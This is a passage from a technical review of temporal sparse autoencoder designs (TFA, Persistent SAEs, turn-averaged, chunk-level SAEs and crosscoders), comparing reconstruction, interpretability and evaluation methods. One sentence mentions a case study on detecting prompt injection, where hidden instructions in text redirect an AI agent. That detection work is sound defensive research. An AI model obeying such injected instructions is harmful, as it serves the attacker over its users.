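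This is weak evidence that the predicted code represents grammar. Suppose each token has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the predicted code is the average of all earlier tokens. In "The old man the boat", the similarity is 0.79 between verb and object and 0.71 between verb and subject. Replacing "old" with "sailors" changes neither number, so an average that uses no grammatical information gives the expected result. A language model also computes its activation at "man" before it reads "the boat", so that activation can't contain the resolved parse. The researchers' own explanation is that the model keeps both readings available until the object appears.

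An experiment with word grids provides better evidence, because it changes the model's output. The researchers placed nine unrelated words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave Gemma a random walk of 500 tokens over it. The model learned from the context to predict neighbouring words. The predicted code showed the grid clearly when projected onto two dimensions, while the other codes showed it only in part. They then edited the last token's representation to match another word's position. Edits with the predicted code moved the model's predictions to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words, while edits with SAE codes essentially never did.

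### One decay coefficient per latent

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* has a much simpler form of memory. Its encoder is that of a BatchTopK SAE, which gives each latent j a value f_j(t) from the current vector alone. Each latent also has a state, which the design updates at every token:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) f_j(t)

The decoder then reconstructs the activation vector from the states:

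â_t = W_dec h(t) + b_dec

The states start at zero in each sequence. Training fits every λ_j together with the encoder and decoder, so nobody has to decide beforehand which latents should be slow. A latent with λ_j = 0 works as it would in an ordinary SAE.

With λ_j = 0.95, a single firing adds 5 percent of its size to the state. If the latent doesn't fire again, the state halves about every 13.5 tokens (ln 0.5 / ln 0.95). The table shows a latent that fires with value 1 on 20 consecutive tokens and then stops.

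| | 1st active token | 10th | 20th | 10 tokens later | 20 tokens later | 50 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The state rises and falls slowly. Neither term in the update can be negative, so the state can't fall by more than 5 percent per token, however abruptly the feature ends. The decoder therefore keeps adding the feature's direction after the feature is gone, unless other latents cancel it. The design caps λ at 0.999, which corresponds to a half-life of about 693 tokens.

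### When memory lowers the loss

A feature's persistence alone does not lead training to raise λ. Suppose the latent in the table correctly detects a feature of magnitude 1 on all 20 tokens. With λ = 0, the reconstruction is perfect. With λ = 0.95 and the same decoder, the slow rise and the tail leave a total squared error of 11.9, compared with 20 if the latent were not used. Carrying information forward increases the error here because the feature can already be detected from each current vector.

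Memory can help when places in the sparse code are scarce. Suppose a feature has magnitude 1 throughout a long passage, but its latent fires on only one token in ten, with value 10. With λ = 0.95, the state settles into a cycle between 0.79 and 1.25, and the average squared error is 0.02. The latent uses a tenth of the places an ordinary latent would need. This would suit the slow latents that fire disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions, because a firing at a comma can still contribute many tokens later.

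These examples may help explain why most learned coefficients are small. When all latents shared one coefficient, training reduced it to about 0.04. With 100 coefficients, each shared by a fixed group of latents, 95 percent of latents had coefficients below about 0.18. With one coefficient per latent, that threshold rose to 0.44. Separate coefficients therefore mainly let a minority of latents become slow.

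Other changes to training have little effect on the distribution. Five starting points for the coefficients gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median from 0.122 to 0.151.

### Reconstruction with 20 entries or hundreds

The sparsity limit in a Persistent SAE applies only to new firings, about 22 per token. The decoder also uses what remains of earlier firings, so it works from hundreds of non-zero entries. To test whether having so many entries explains the reconstruction quality, the researchers kept only the 20 largest for each token and measured the variance explained again. They also trained a TFA for the same comparison.

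| Model | Design | 20 largest entries | All entries | Entries the decoder reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 19 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.907 | 0.910 | 19 |
| Pythia-160M | Temporal SAE | 0.922 | 0.924 | 19 |
| Pythia-160M | Persistent SAE | 0.921 | 0.933 | 476 |
| Pythia-160M | TFA | 0.238 | 0.913 | 2,661 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.717 | 0.729 | 20 |
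| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.694 | 0.707 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal SAE | 0.681 | 0.702 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Persistent SAE | 0.689 | 0.725 | 560 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TFA | 0.294 | 0.623 | 3,678 |

With all its entries, the Persistent SAE is about as good as a BatchTopK SAE. With 20 entries, it is slightly worse on Pythia and 0.028 worse on Gemma, where it also falls just below the Matryoshka SAE. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the design does as well as standard SAEs under an equal budget, which is roughly right, but the memory doesn't improve reconstruction in either case.

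The fair count depends on the purpose. For storing or transmitting a text's codes, 22 new values per token are enough, because anyone who knows the coefficients can compute the states from those values. For explaining a single reconstruction, all 476 or 560 entries matter, although most are small. Keeping only 20 entries isn't quite fair to a Persistent SAE, because its decoder could use the rest during training. It is even less fair to TFA, whose predicted code spreads its content over thousands of entries.

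TFA's attention layer operates on codes of 16,384 latents, so it needs four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, or about 1.07 billion parameters in total. The Persistent SAE adds 16,384 coefficients. TFA had 15 to 43 times as many parameters as an ordinary SAE and still reconstructed less accurately. But *Priors in Time* found that much smaller attention matrices gave similar reconstruction, so TFA may not need most of those parameters.

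The comparison may also understate TFA's performance. TFA matched a BatchTopK SAE in its original tests but is 0.11 behind here on Gemma. The retrained version used half a billion activation vectors instead of a billion, and a lower learning rate. Giving each design the same number of tokens is fair, but one with a large attention layer may need more training. The result is good evidence that the Persistent SAE needs less training, but weaker evidence that it is the better design.

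### Smoothness and interpretability

The states of slow latents (the 1 percent with the highest λ) were smooth, scoring 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (lower is smoother). Much of this smoothness comes from the update rule, which multiplies any change by 1 − λ. Before averaging, the same latents' values scored 0.21 and 0.26, rougher than those of an ordinary SAE, so the smooth states are not evidence that the encoder found smooth features.

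To score interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each latent from its strongest activations and then use the description to predict where the latent fires.

| Model | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Persistent, all | Persistent, slowest 1% | Persistent, fastest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

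The fastest half of the Persistent SAE's latents match or beat the full dictionaries of the ordinary SAEs, but the Persistent SAE as a whole scores slightly lower. Fast latents often respond to a fixed string, such as the start of an SQL command, while slow ones cover broader subjects, such as cancer studies or extreme weather. A short description of a broad subject may not predict which exact tokens make its latent fire. The test also scores only the firings, so it doesn't measure whether the states of slow latents are easier to understand.

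### Subject probes and averaging after training

The states of slow latents contain a lot of information about a text's subject. The researchers joined passages from five MMLU subjects and trained linear probes to identify the subject at each token. They also added memory to an already trained BatchTopK SAE by averaging its codes over time with the same update rule. The table gives the results on Gemma. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The variance explained for the averaged codes was computed after refitting the decoder.

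| Codes | Variance explained | Probe on 1% of latents | Probe on all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 (random) | 0.79 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 (random) | 0.85 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 (random) | 0.91 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.65 (random) | 0.87 |
| Averaged, learned λ for each latent | 0.73 | 0.56 (slowest) | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.56 (random), 0.80 (slowest) | 0.83 |

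When only 164 latents are used, the Persistent SAE's slowest ones do far better than the alternatives and nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels. Learning the coefficients after training the encoder preserves reconstruction but doesn't concentrate subject information in the slowest latents. Getting both requires training the encoder and coefficients together.

With all latents, though, simple averaging at λ = 0.9 scores 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that its design outperforms all the averaging baselines, but this is true only for small sets of latents or when reconstruction matters too. Someone who only wants to know the subject could average an ordinary SAE's codes and use all the latents. Averaging helps because neighbouring tokens nearly always share a subject, so their codes provide repeated evidence about it.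 It should help less just after a change of subject, when the state still contains the old one, but the probe score combines all tokens and doesn't show this.

In a case study on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, the slow latents showed the attack more clearly over the next 350 tokens than fast latents or ordinary SAEs did.

### Fixed decay and attention

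The two designs are built on different assumptions about how the past matters. In a Persistent SAE, each latent carries forward only its own activity, and the influence of a firing always shrinks at the same rate. This suits features that stay active better than features that return after a gap. If a name returns after 50 tokens, a latent with λ = 0.95 has kept less than 8 percent of the original state. TFA's attention can use the earlier mention directly, however far back it is, and ignore the tokens between. It can also let one feature predict another, for example when "appeals" makes "affirmed" more likely.

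With the fixed decay, a person can read each latent's timescale directly from its coefficient. TFA has no such number, and its memory depends on attention weights that change with every token.

The Persistent SAE paper also tests whether links between latents would help. It extends the experiment in which earlier latents correct a fixed BatchTopK SAE by letting each earlier latent also add the directions of eight others. The correction worked better when those eight were the latents with the most similar directions than when they were latents that often fired nearby. So the useful information from the past lay mostly along a latent's own direction, which supports the simpler design. But the test measures only reconstruction, and a link can matter for understanding a model even if it hardly reduces the error.

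### No recovery test for either design

Neither paper plants features and checks whether its design recovers them, in the main text or the appendices. A NeurIPS abstract, also titled *Priors in Time*, reports that ordinary SAEs recover concepts less well as a text goes on, but it calls for new designs without testing one. *Crosscoding Through Time* includes other temporal designs in its synthetic tests, though its abstract doesn't name them.

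A recovery test would first have to decide which code to score, the latent's firings or its state. For the latent in the earlier table, with λ = 0.95 and a feature that lasts 20 tokens, the firings match the feature perfectly, so their F1 is 1. Thresholding the state gives an F1 of at most 0.58, because the state rises and falls late. For a topic that lasts 1,000 tokens, the state's F1 would reach 0.99. The same dictionary could therefore look excellent or poor depending on which code is scored and how long the planted feature lasts.

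With TFA, a lasting feature might appear in the novel code when it starts and in the predicted code afterwards. Scoring only the novel code would then miss the feature for most of its duration. Although the two codes could use the same latent, in practice they used largely separate parts of the dictionary, so TFA might learn two latents for one feature. Only a test with planted features could confirm this.

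An experimenter could also use planted features to test whether λ reflects how long a feature lasts or how hard it is to detect, for instance because of noise or competition for places in the sparse code. The test would have to vary run length and detection difficulty separately.

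## What happens when one code describes several tokens?

The designs so far give every token its own code, even when earlier tokens influence that code. A single code can also describe a span of tokens, such as a passage or a turn in a conversation. Latents trained this way describe a text's subject, style and purpose better than token-by-token latents, but they lose most of the detail about individual tokens. They can also merge features just because those features occur in the same passages, and tests on real text can't detect this.

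### What averaging does to a signal

The simplest way to give a span one code is to average its activation vectors and encode the average. Suppose a feature has magnitude 4 whenever it is active, and overlap with other features adds interference with a standard deviation of 1, independently on each token. The table shows the effect of averaging 16 tokens.

| Signal | On one active token | In the average | Average, relative to interference |
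|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active on all 16 tokens | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Feature active on 4 tokens | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature active on 1 token | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interference | 1 | 0.25 | – |

Averaging over 16 tokens leaves the constant feature unchanged, reduces the interference by a factor of √16 = 4, and shrinks the feature that fires once to a sixteenth of its size. In a span of n tokens, averaging makes a feature stand out more from the interference if it is active on more than √n tokens, and less if it is active on fewer. This threshold is 4 tokens in a span of 16 and about 23 in a span of 512.

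Interference shrinks this much only if it is independent from token to token. If it came from features whose runs last 20 tokens on average, as in the earlier Markov example, averaging over 16 tokens would reduce it by only about 12 percent.

Averaging also makes weak but lasting features more likely to enter the sparse code. In an earlier example, one feature had magnitude 0.8 on each of 100 tokens and another had magnitude 8 on a single token. In the average over the 100 tokens, the lasting feature still has magnitude 0.8, while the brief one falls to 0.08. A TopK SAE trained on averages would therefore be more likely to encode the lasting feature.

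These averages depend on token order, unlike the training data of a token-by-token SAE. For example, the Markov feature with a firing rate of 1 percent appears in about 1.7 percent of 16-token spans, at an average of 57 percent of its full strength. If we shuffled the tokens across texts before averaging, it would appear in 15 percent of spans, at an average of 7 percent of its full strength. An SAE trained on averages could therefore do badly on independently drawn vectors and still work well on text.

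Averaging discards token order within the span. It also does not distinguish a feature's strength from its duration, because a feature with magnitude 4 on half the tokens has the same average as one with magnitude 2 on all of them.

### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der and colleagues apply this idea to conversations with a chatbot. For a turn of T tokens, the SAE receives the average

ā = (1/T) Σ a_t

and minimises ‖ā − dec(enc(ā))‖², where enc and dec are the encoder and decoder of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Nothing else changes, because the average has as many dimensions as a single activation vector.

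They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents with k = 128 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. One pass through the data gave 266 million tokens but only 1.58 million turns, so a turn-averaged SAE has about 168 times fewer training examples from the same text. The loss of information is smaller than that because the tokens within a turn are far from independent.

They also trained two hybrids. The decoupled version has one SAE for the turn's average and another for each token's difference from it. The nested version is a single SAE trained to rebuild each token's vector from all its latents and the turn's average from half of them. The table gives each design's squared error as a share of the squared length of its input, so always predicting zero would score 1.

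| Design | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-by-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than predicting zero, so its codes can't show where in a turn something happened. The token-by-token SAE also does poorly on turn averages, because they differ from the vectors it was trained on. The nested version handles both single tokens and averages with little loss.

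A turn's average also includes tokens that the language model had not yet processed at the start of the turn, so the code is available only when the turn ends. This matters for monitoring a model while it generates text.

### Complete descriptions and distinctive ones

To compare the latents as descriptions of a turn, Der and colleagues had a language model label each latent. They then combined the tokens' codes across the turn, by summing each latent's values or taking their maximum, and listed the strongest latents.

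One test turn read "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The turn-averaged list included a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits. The token-by-token list included latents for numerical reasoning but none for errors. The researchers chose this example and a few others by hand because the contrast was clear.

The larger tests gave opposite rankings. When a judge used a list of labels to pick the right turn out of ten, the token-by-token SAE was best, with 95.0 percent correct using maxima and 87.0 percent using sums, compared with 73.9 percent for the turn-averaged SAE. But when a judge chose which of two lists described a turn more completely, the turn-averaged list won 87.9 percent of its comparisons.

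Both results fit the averaging example. Averaging nearly erases a rare word that identifies a turn, but it preserves a tone or subject that runs through the whole turn.

The completeness test favours the turn-averaged SAE, though. The judge compared each list with a summary of 24 properties, such as tone, audience and intent. The model writing the summary was told not to quote or paraphrase the turn, so a latent that precisely detected a particular word would earn little credit.

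The judges' verdicts also depended on the prompt. In one setup, where the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, the turn-averaged list won 49 percent of its comparisons, no better than chance. In three other setups, it won 63 to 83 percent. In a comparison based on text embeddings, which needs no judge, the turn-averaged SAE scored slightly higher, with an average similarity of 0.663 against 0.647 for summed token codes.

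A fixed number of latents per turn also has the practical advantage of making attribution graphs smaller. These graphs estimate how strongly each latent influences later latents and the output. For ten turns totalling 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 active latents per code in each layer, a graph would have about 128,000 nodes with token-by-token codes and about 5,000 with turn-averaged ones. However, when the researchers changed activations to check the estimated influences, the turn-averaged graphs matched the measured effects less well than the other graphs did.

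### Other spans and other targets

One code can also describe a span other than a turn. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) trains a small TopK SAE, with 256 latents and k = 13, on averaged activations of GPT-2 Medium for reasoning prompts. The SAE's loss penalizes covariance between different latents, which discourages them from rising and falling together. This should reduce duplicates, but if two real features usually occur together, merging them into one latent would also lower the penalty.

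*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) gives each step in a chain of reasoning its own code. The encoder and decoder both take the earlier steps as input, so the code only has to hold what the current step adds. This resembles the novel code in TFA. However, the decoder generates the step's text instead of rebuilding an activation vector, so comparing the latents with planted directions would be harder.

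Wang and colleagues ask whether a longer span alone is enough. A dictionary trained to reconstruct an average is still rewarded for capturing any wording or formatting that survives the averaging. They therefore compare three designs, all trained on pairs of neighbouring chunks, A and B, from the same document. Each chunk is 32 to 512 tokens long, and the language model processes it without access to the other.

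Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activation vectors of the two chunks, and let μ̂(μ_A) be the decoder's output when the encoder receives μ_A. Leaving out a small term that revives inactive latents, the losses are

Mean-Chunk: ‖μ̂(μ_A) − μ_A‖²

Cross-Chunk: ½‖μ̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ½‖μ̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖²

Mean-Chunk is a turn-averaged SAE for ordinary text, while Cross-Chunk predicts each chunk from its neighbour. Joint-Chunk does both with one code. All 65,536 latents rebuild the chunk itself, and the first 32,768 also predict its neighbour. In the main experiments, the reconstruction error has a weight of 0.8 and the prediction error 0.2, after each is scaled by the error of always predicting the mean.

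The target changes what is worth learning. Suppose chunk A contains a rare topic with magnitude 4 and an unusual phrase with magnitude 3, and their directions are at right angles. The topic returns in the next chunk nine times out of ten, but the phrase never does. For Mean-Chunk, a latent for the topic lowers the squared error by 16 and one for the phrase lowers it by 9. For Cross-Chunk, the best prediction for the topic is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so a latent for the topic lowers the expected squared error by 3.6², or about 13, while one for the phrase doesn't lower it at all.

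Cross-Chunk needs dependence between tokens even more than averaging does, because with independent draws the best prediction would be the same constant every time.

In real text, a dense network with no sparsity limit explained 68 percent of the variance in one chunk's average from the chunk next to it. This dependence comes from the text itself, because the language model had read the two chunks separately. It probably reflects shared language, genre and formatting as well as subject. Using a sparse code, Joint-Chunk explained 67 percent of the variance in the neighboring chunk's average, while still explaining 93 percent of the variance in the chunk it had read.

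### Chunk-level and token-level latents compared

Wang and colleagues trained all the designs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens from the Pile and an average of 128 active latents per code. Their baselines were a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, the design from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*.

The test used 1,000 random latents from each dictionary. For each latent, a judge read ten passages that strongly activated it. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of its passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern. In these samples, 34.8 percent of the latents from Mean-Chunk were high-level, compared with 17.2 percent from BatchTopK. Chance can't explain a gap this large between samples of 1,000. But the count measures how abstract the latents are, so a latent that perfectly matched a model's feature for one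 particular word would not count as high-level.

In a retrieval test, each dictionary's codes were used to pick out, from 749 candidates of equal length, the passage that came from the same document as a given passage. The two passages shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two baselines. The result is useful, but the test is close to what Cross-Chunk was trained for, since its codes have to contain whatever a chunk shares with its neighbour.

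A test on scientific papers helps separate the effect of the span from that of the target. Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes over each paper's text, but for the chunk-level designs they averaged the activation vectors before encoding. The share of a paper's nearest neighbours that came from the same field was 66.7 percent for BatchTopK, 67.8 percent for the Temporal SAE, 66.6 percent for Mean-Chunk and 70.6 percent for Cross-Chunk. Averaging before encoding was no better than averaging afterwards, and the gain came with predicting a neighbouring chunk, as Cross-Chunk does.

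### Persistence lift

As before, a latent's persistence lift is how much more often it fires in both chunks of a neighbouring pair than in both chunks of a pair from different documents. Wang and colleagues average the lift over a dictionary's latents. The comparison pairs have matching lengths, because a longer chunk gives a token-level latent more chances to fire.

The Cross-Chunk design scored highest, but the size of its score is hard to interpret because it depends on how often latents fire. If a latent fires in a share p of chunks, its lift can't exceed p(1 − p).

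Suppose one latent fires in 1 percent of chunks, and whenever it fires in one chunk of a neighbouring pair, it also fires in the other. Its lift is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. Another latent fires in half of all chunks, and in both chunks of 30 percent of neighbouring pairs, so its lift is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The common latent scores about five times as high although it is much less persistent. Dividing each lift by p(1 − p), where p is the latent's firing rate, would give the correlation between neighbouring chunks, which is 1 for the rare latent and 0.2 for the common one.

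### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Language models that reason step by step sometimes backtrack, meaning they revise an earlier choice after running into a problem. They often write "wait" when they do, and a token-level latent may respond to that word instead of the backtracking.

Wang and colleagues chose one latent per dictionary for backtracking and set its threshold so that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents exceeded it. They tested the latents on passages that another language model had rewritten to keep the backtracking but remove the telltale words. Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66 percent of these passages, while the latents from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5 percent.

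The rewriting makes the comparison uneven because it removed the words that the two token-level latents had responded to. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by noting that someone searching for examples of reasoning will find many passages without such words. On the original passages, where the words could appear, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall across the five kinds of reasoning in the study.

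The scoring also affects the comparison, because a token-level latent's score for a document is its highest value over several hundred tokens, while a chunk-level latent's score is its highest value over only a few chunks. The token-level latent has more chances to reach a high value in an ordinary document, so it may need a higher threshold. When the researchers averaged the token-level codes over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, BatchTopK's recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its rejection of passages with the words but no backtracking rose by 24 points. Using a single latent per concept also disadvantages any dictionary that spreads a concept over several latents, as the SAEs for board games did.

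The result is good evidence that Mean-Chunk has a latent that detects backtracking across different wordings, but weaker evidence that the token-level dictionaries lack this information.

### From layers to positions

A crosscoder keeps separate weights for each vector it reads instead of averaging them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for reading several layers of a language model at once. All the layers share one code,

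f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l + b_enc)

and each layer has its own decoder,

â^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l

where a^l is the activation vector at layer l for one token. A latent therefore has one value but a separate direction in each layer. A feature that stays in the model for ten layers needs one latent instead of ten, even if its direction drifts on the way.

In an 18-layer model, the crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss.

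*Crosscoding Through Time* applies the idea across positions in a text. The vectors a^l then come from different tokens in a window, and one code has to rebuild all of them. (A 2025 paper with the same main title, *Crosscoding Through Time*, uses crosscoders to compare checkpoints saved during a model's training. In that paper, "time" means training time, not position in a text.)

Separate weights for each token let a crosscoder represent order. Suppose the window has two tokens, feature 1 points along (1, 0), and feature 2 points along (0, 1). "Feature 1, then feature 2" and "feature 2, then feature 1" have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). A crosscoder can have one latent with the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the first sequence and another with the columns swapped for the second. A crosscoder could also represent "appeals" followed by "affirmed" with a single latent.

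The shared value also forces a latent with columns of equal length to add the same amount at both positions. If a feature's magnitude is 4 on one token and 2 on the next, the latent's best value is 3, with a squared error of 2. Earlier, such changes in magnitude helped identify which features were active on several tokens, but a crosscoder can represent them only by combining several latents.

Whether sharing pays off during training depends on the sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each latent's value by the summed lengths of its columns:

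penalty = Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖W_dec,i^l‖

Suppose a feature has magnitude 4 on all eight tokens of a window. One latent shared across the tokens, with eight columns of length 1, has a penalty of 4 × 8 = 32. Eight latents with one column each have a total penalty of 8 × 4 = 32, so this loss doesn't favour either arrangement. Lindsey and colleagues also discuss treating all of a latent's columns as one long vector. The shared latent's penalty would then be 4 × √8, or about 11, and training would favour it. A TopK limit would also favour it, because the shared latent takes up one place instead of eight.

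### What temporal crosscoders achieve on real text

Temporal crosscoders led on both of TempBench's synthetic tasks. They also did best on two of its four real-world tasks, more than any other design. Other designs matched or beat them on the remaining two, so the results don't support using a crosscoder for everything.

The abstract reports that temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40 percent higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15 percent more effective at inducing it. Both figures are relative, so a 40 percent higher detection rate could mean 70 percent instead of 50, or 7 percent instead of 5, which would have very different practical value.

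The meaning also depends on how the test identifies backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark backtracking in 300 reasoning traces and separately measured it by matching tokens in the output. A latent for the word "wait" could do well on a test that counts such words, but if a judge reads the passage, the latent has to track the change of plan. A window should help more when a judge is used, because the change of plan involves several tokens.

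Using a latent to induce backtracking gives stronger evidence than using it to detect backtracking, since a latent could fire on backtracking without influencing it. But several directions can push a model towards the same behaviour, so inducing backtracking doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction as a unit.

### The price of a window

A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for every position in its window. With 2,304 model dimensions and 16,384 latents, an ordinary SAE has about 75 million weights, while a crosscoder with a window of eight tokens would have about 604 million. The crosscoder would also have to learn a feature that fires on a single token as eight separate latents, one for each position where the feature can appear.

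A code also can't describe tokens that come before its window. A topic that lasts 1,000 tokens fills 125 separate windows of eight, and nothing in the design links their codes. Windows that don't overlap can also split a phrase in two. Lindsey and colleagues tried limiting each latent to a few neighbouring layers and found no number of layers that gave a clearly better balance of compute and performance. Text may have no natural window width either, because timescales vary widely between latents.

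Averaging doesn't need more weights for longer spans. Der and colleagues applied their SAE to documents of 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, about 150 times longer than a typical training turn, and still found latents for the main subjects. But averaging over a longer span dilutes brief topics more. A topic that fills 300 tokens of a 30,000-token document keeps 1 percent of its magnitude.

### Useful latents and true features

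In an earlier example, a passage alternated between two features, A and B, each with magnitude 0.5. Blending them increased a Temporal SAE's reconstruction error, so training penalized it. Averaging over an even number of tokens removes that penalty, because every span from such a passage has the average 0.25A + 0.25B, and one latent halfway between A and B reconstructs it perfectly. That latent's cosine similarity with either feature is only 0.71.

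If some passages contained only A, training would favor learning A separately. Merging is therefore most likely for features that nearly always appear in the same passages, such as the vocabulary and style of one genre. One turn-averaged latent is labeled "Enthusiastic, engaging explanations of technical and factual topics". The model may represent this as one feature, or the latent may combine a tone with a kind of content. Tests of how well the label describes a turn would give the same result in both cases.

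Cross-Chunk can merge features in another way, because its decoder predicts the next chunk. Suppose a chunk containing A is followed by one containing A half the time and C the other half, where A and C are at right angles and both have magnitude 4. The best prediction is 2A + 2C, so the latent's decoder column points halfway between A and C, however much data there is. Its encoder may still detect A correctly. The merged decoder direction could be one reason why Mean-Chunk, whose decoder reconstructs the chunk itself, had the highest steering score in the study by Wang and colleagues.

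Steering can't rule out merging either, since pushing a model along a blend of A and B would also move its output towards their common topic. Der and colleagues list as future work a benchmark with a known ground truth that doesn't depend on any language model's judgement.

For turn-averaged SAEs and Mean-Chunk, such a benchmark could use the MCC unchanged, because each latent still has one direction. The nested SAE would be a useful comparison because it must also reconstruct single tokens, which favors separating A from B. A crosscoder latent has a direction for every position. If one points along A at the first token and along B at the second, the experimenter has to decide whether it represents the fact that B follows A or merges two features.
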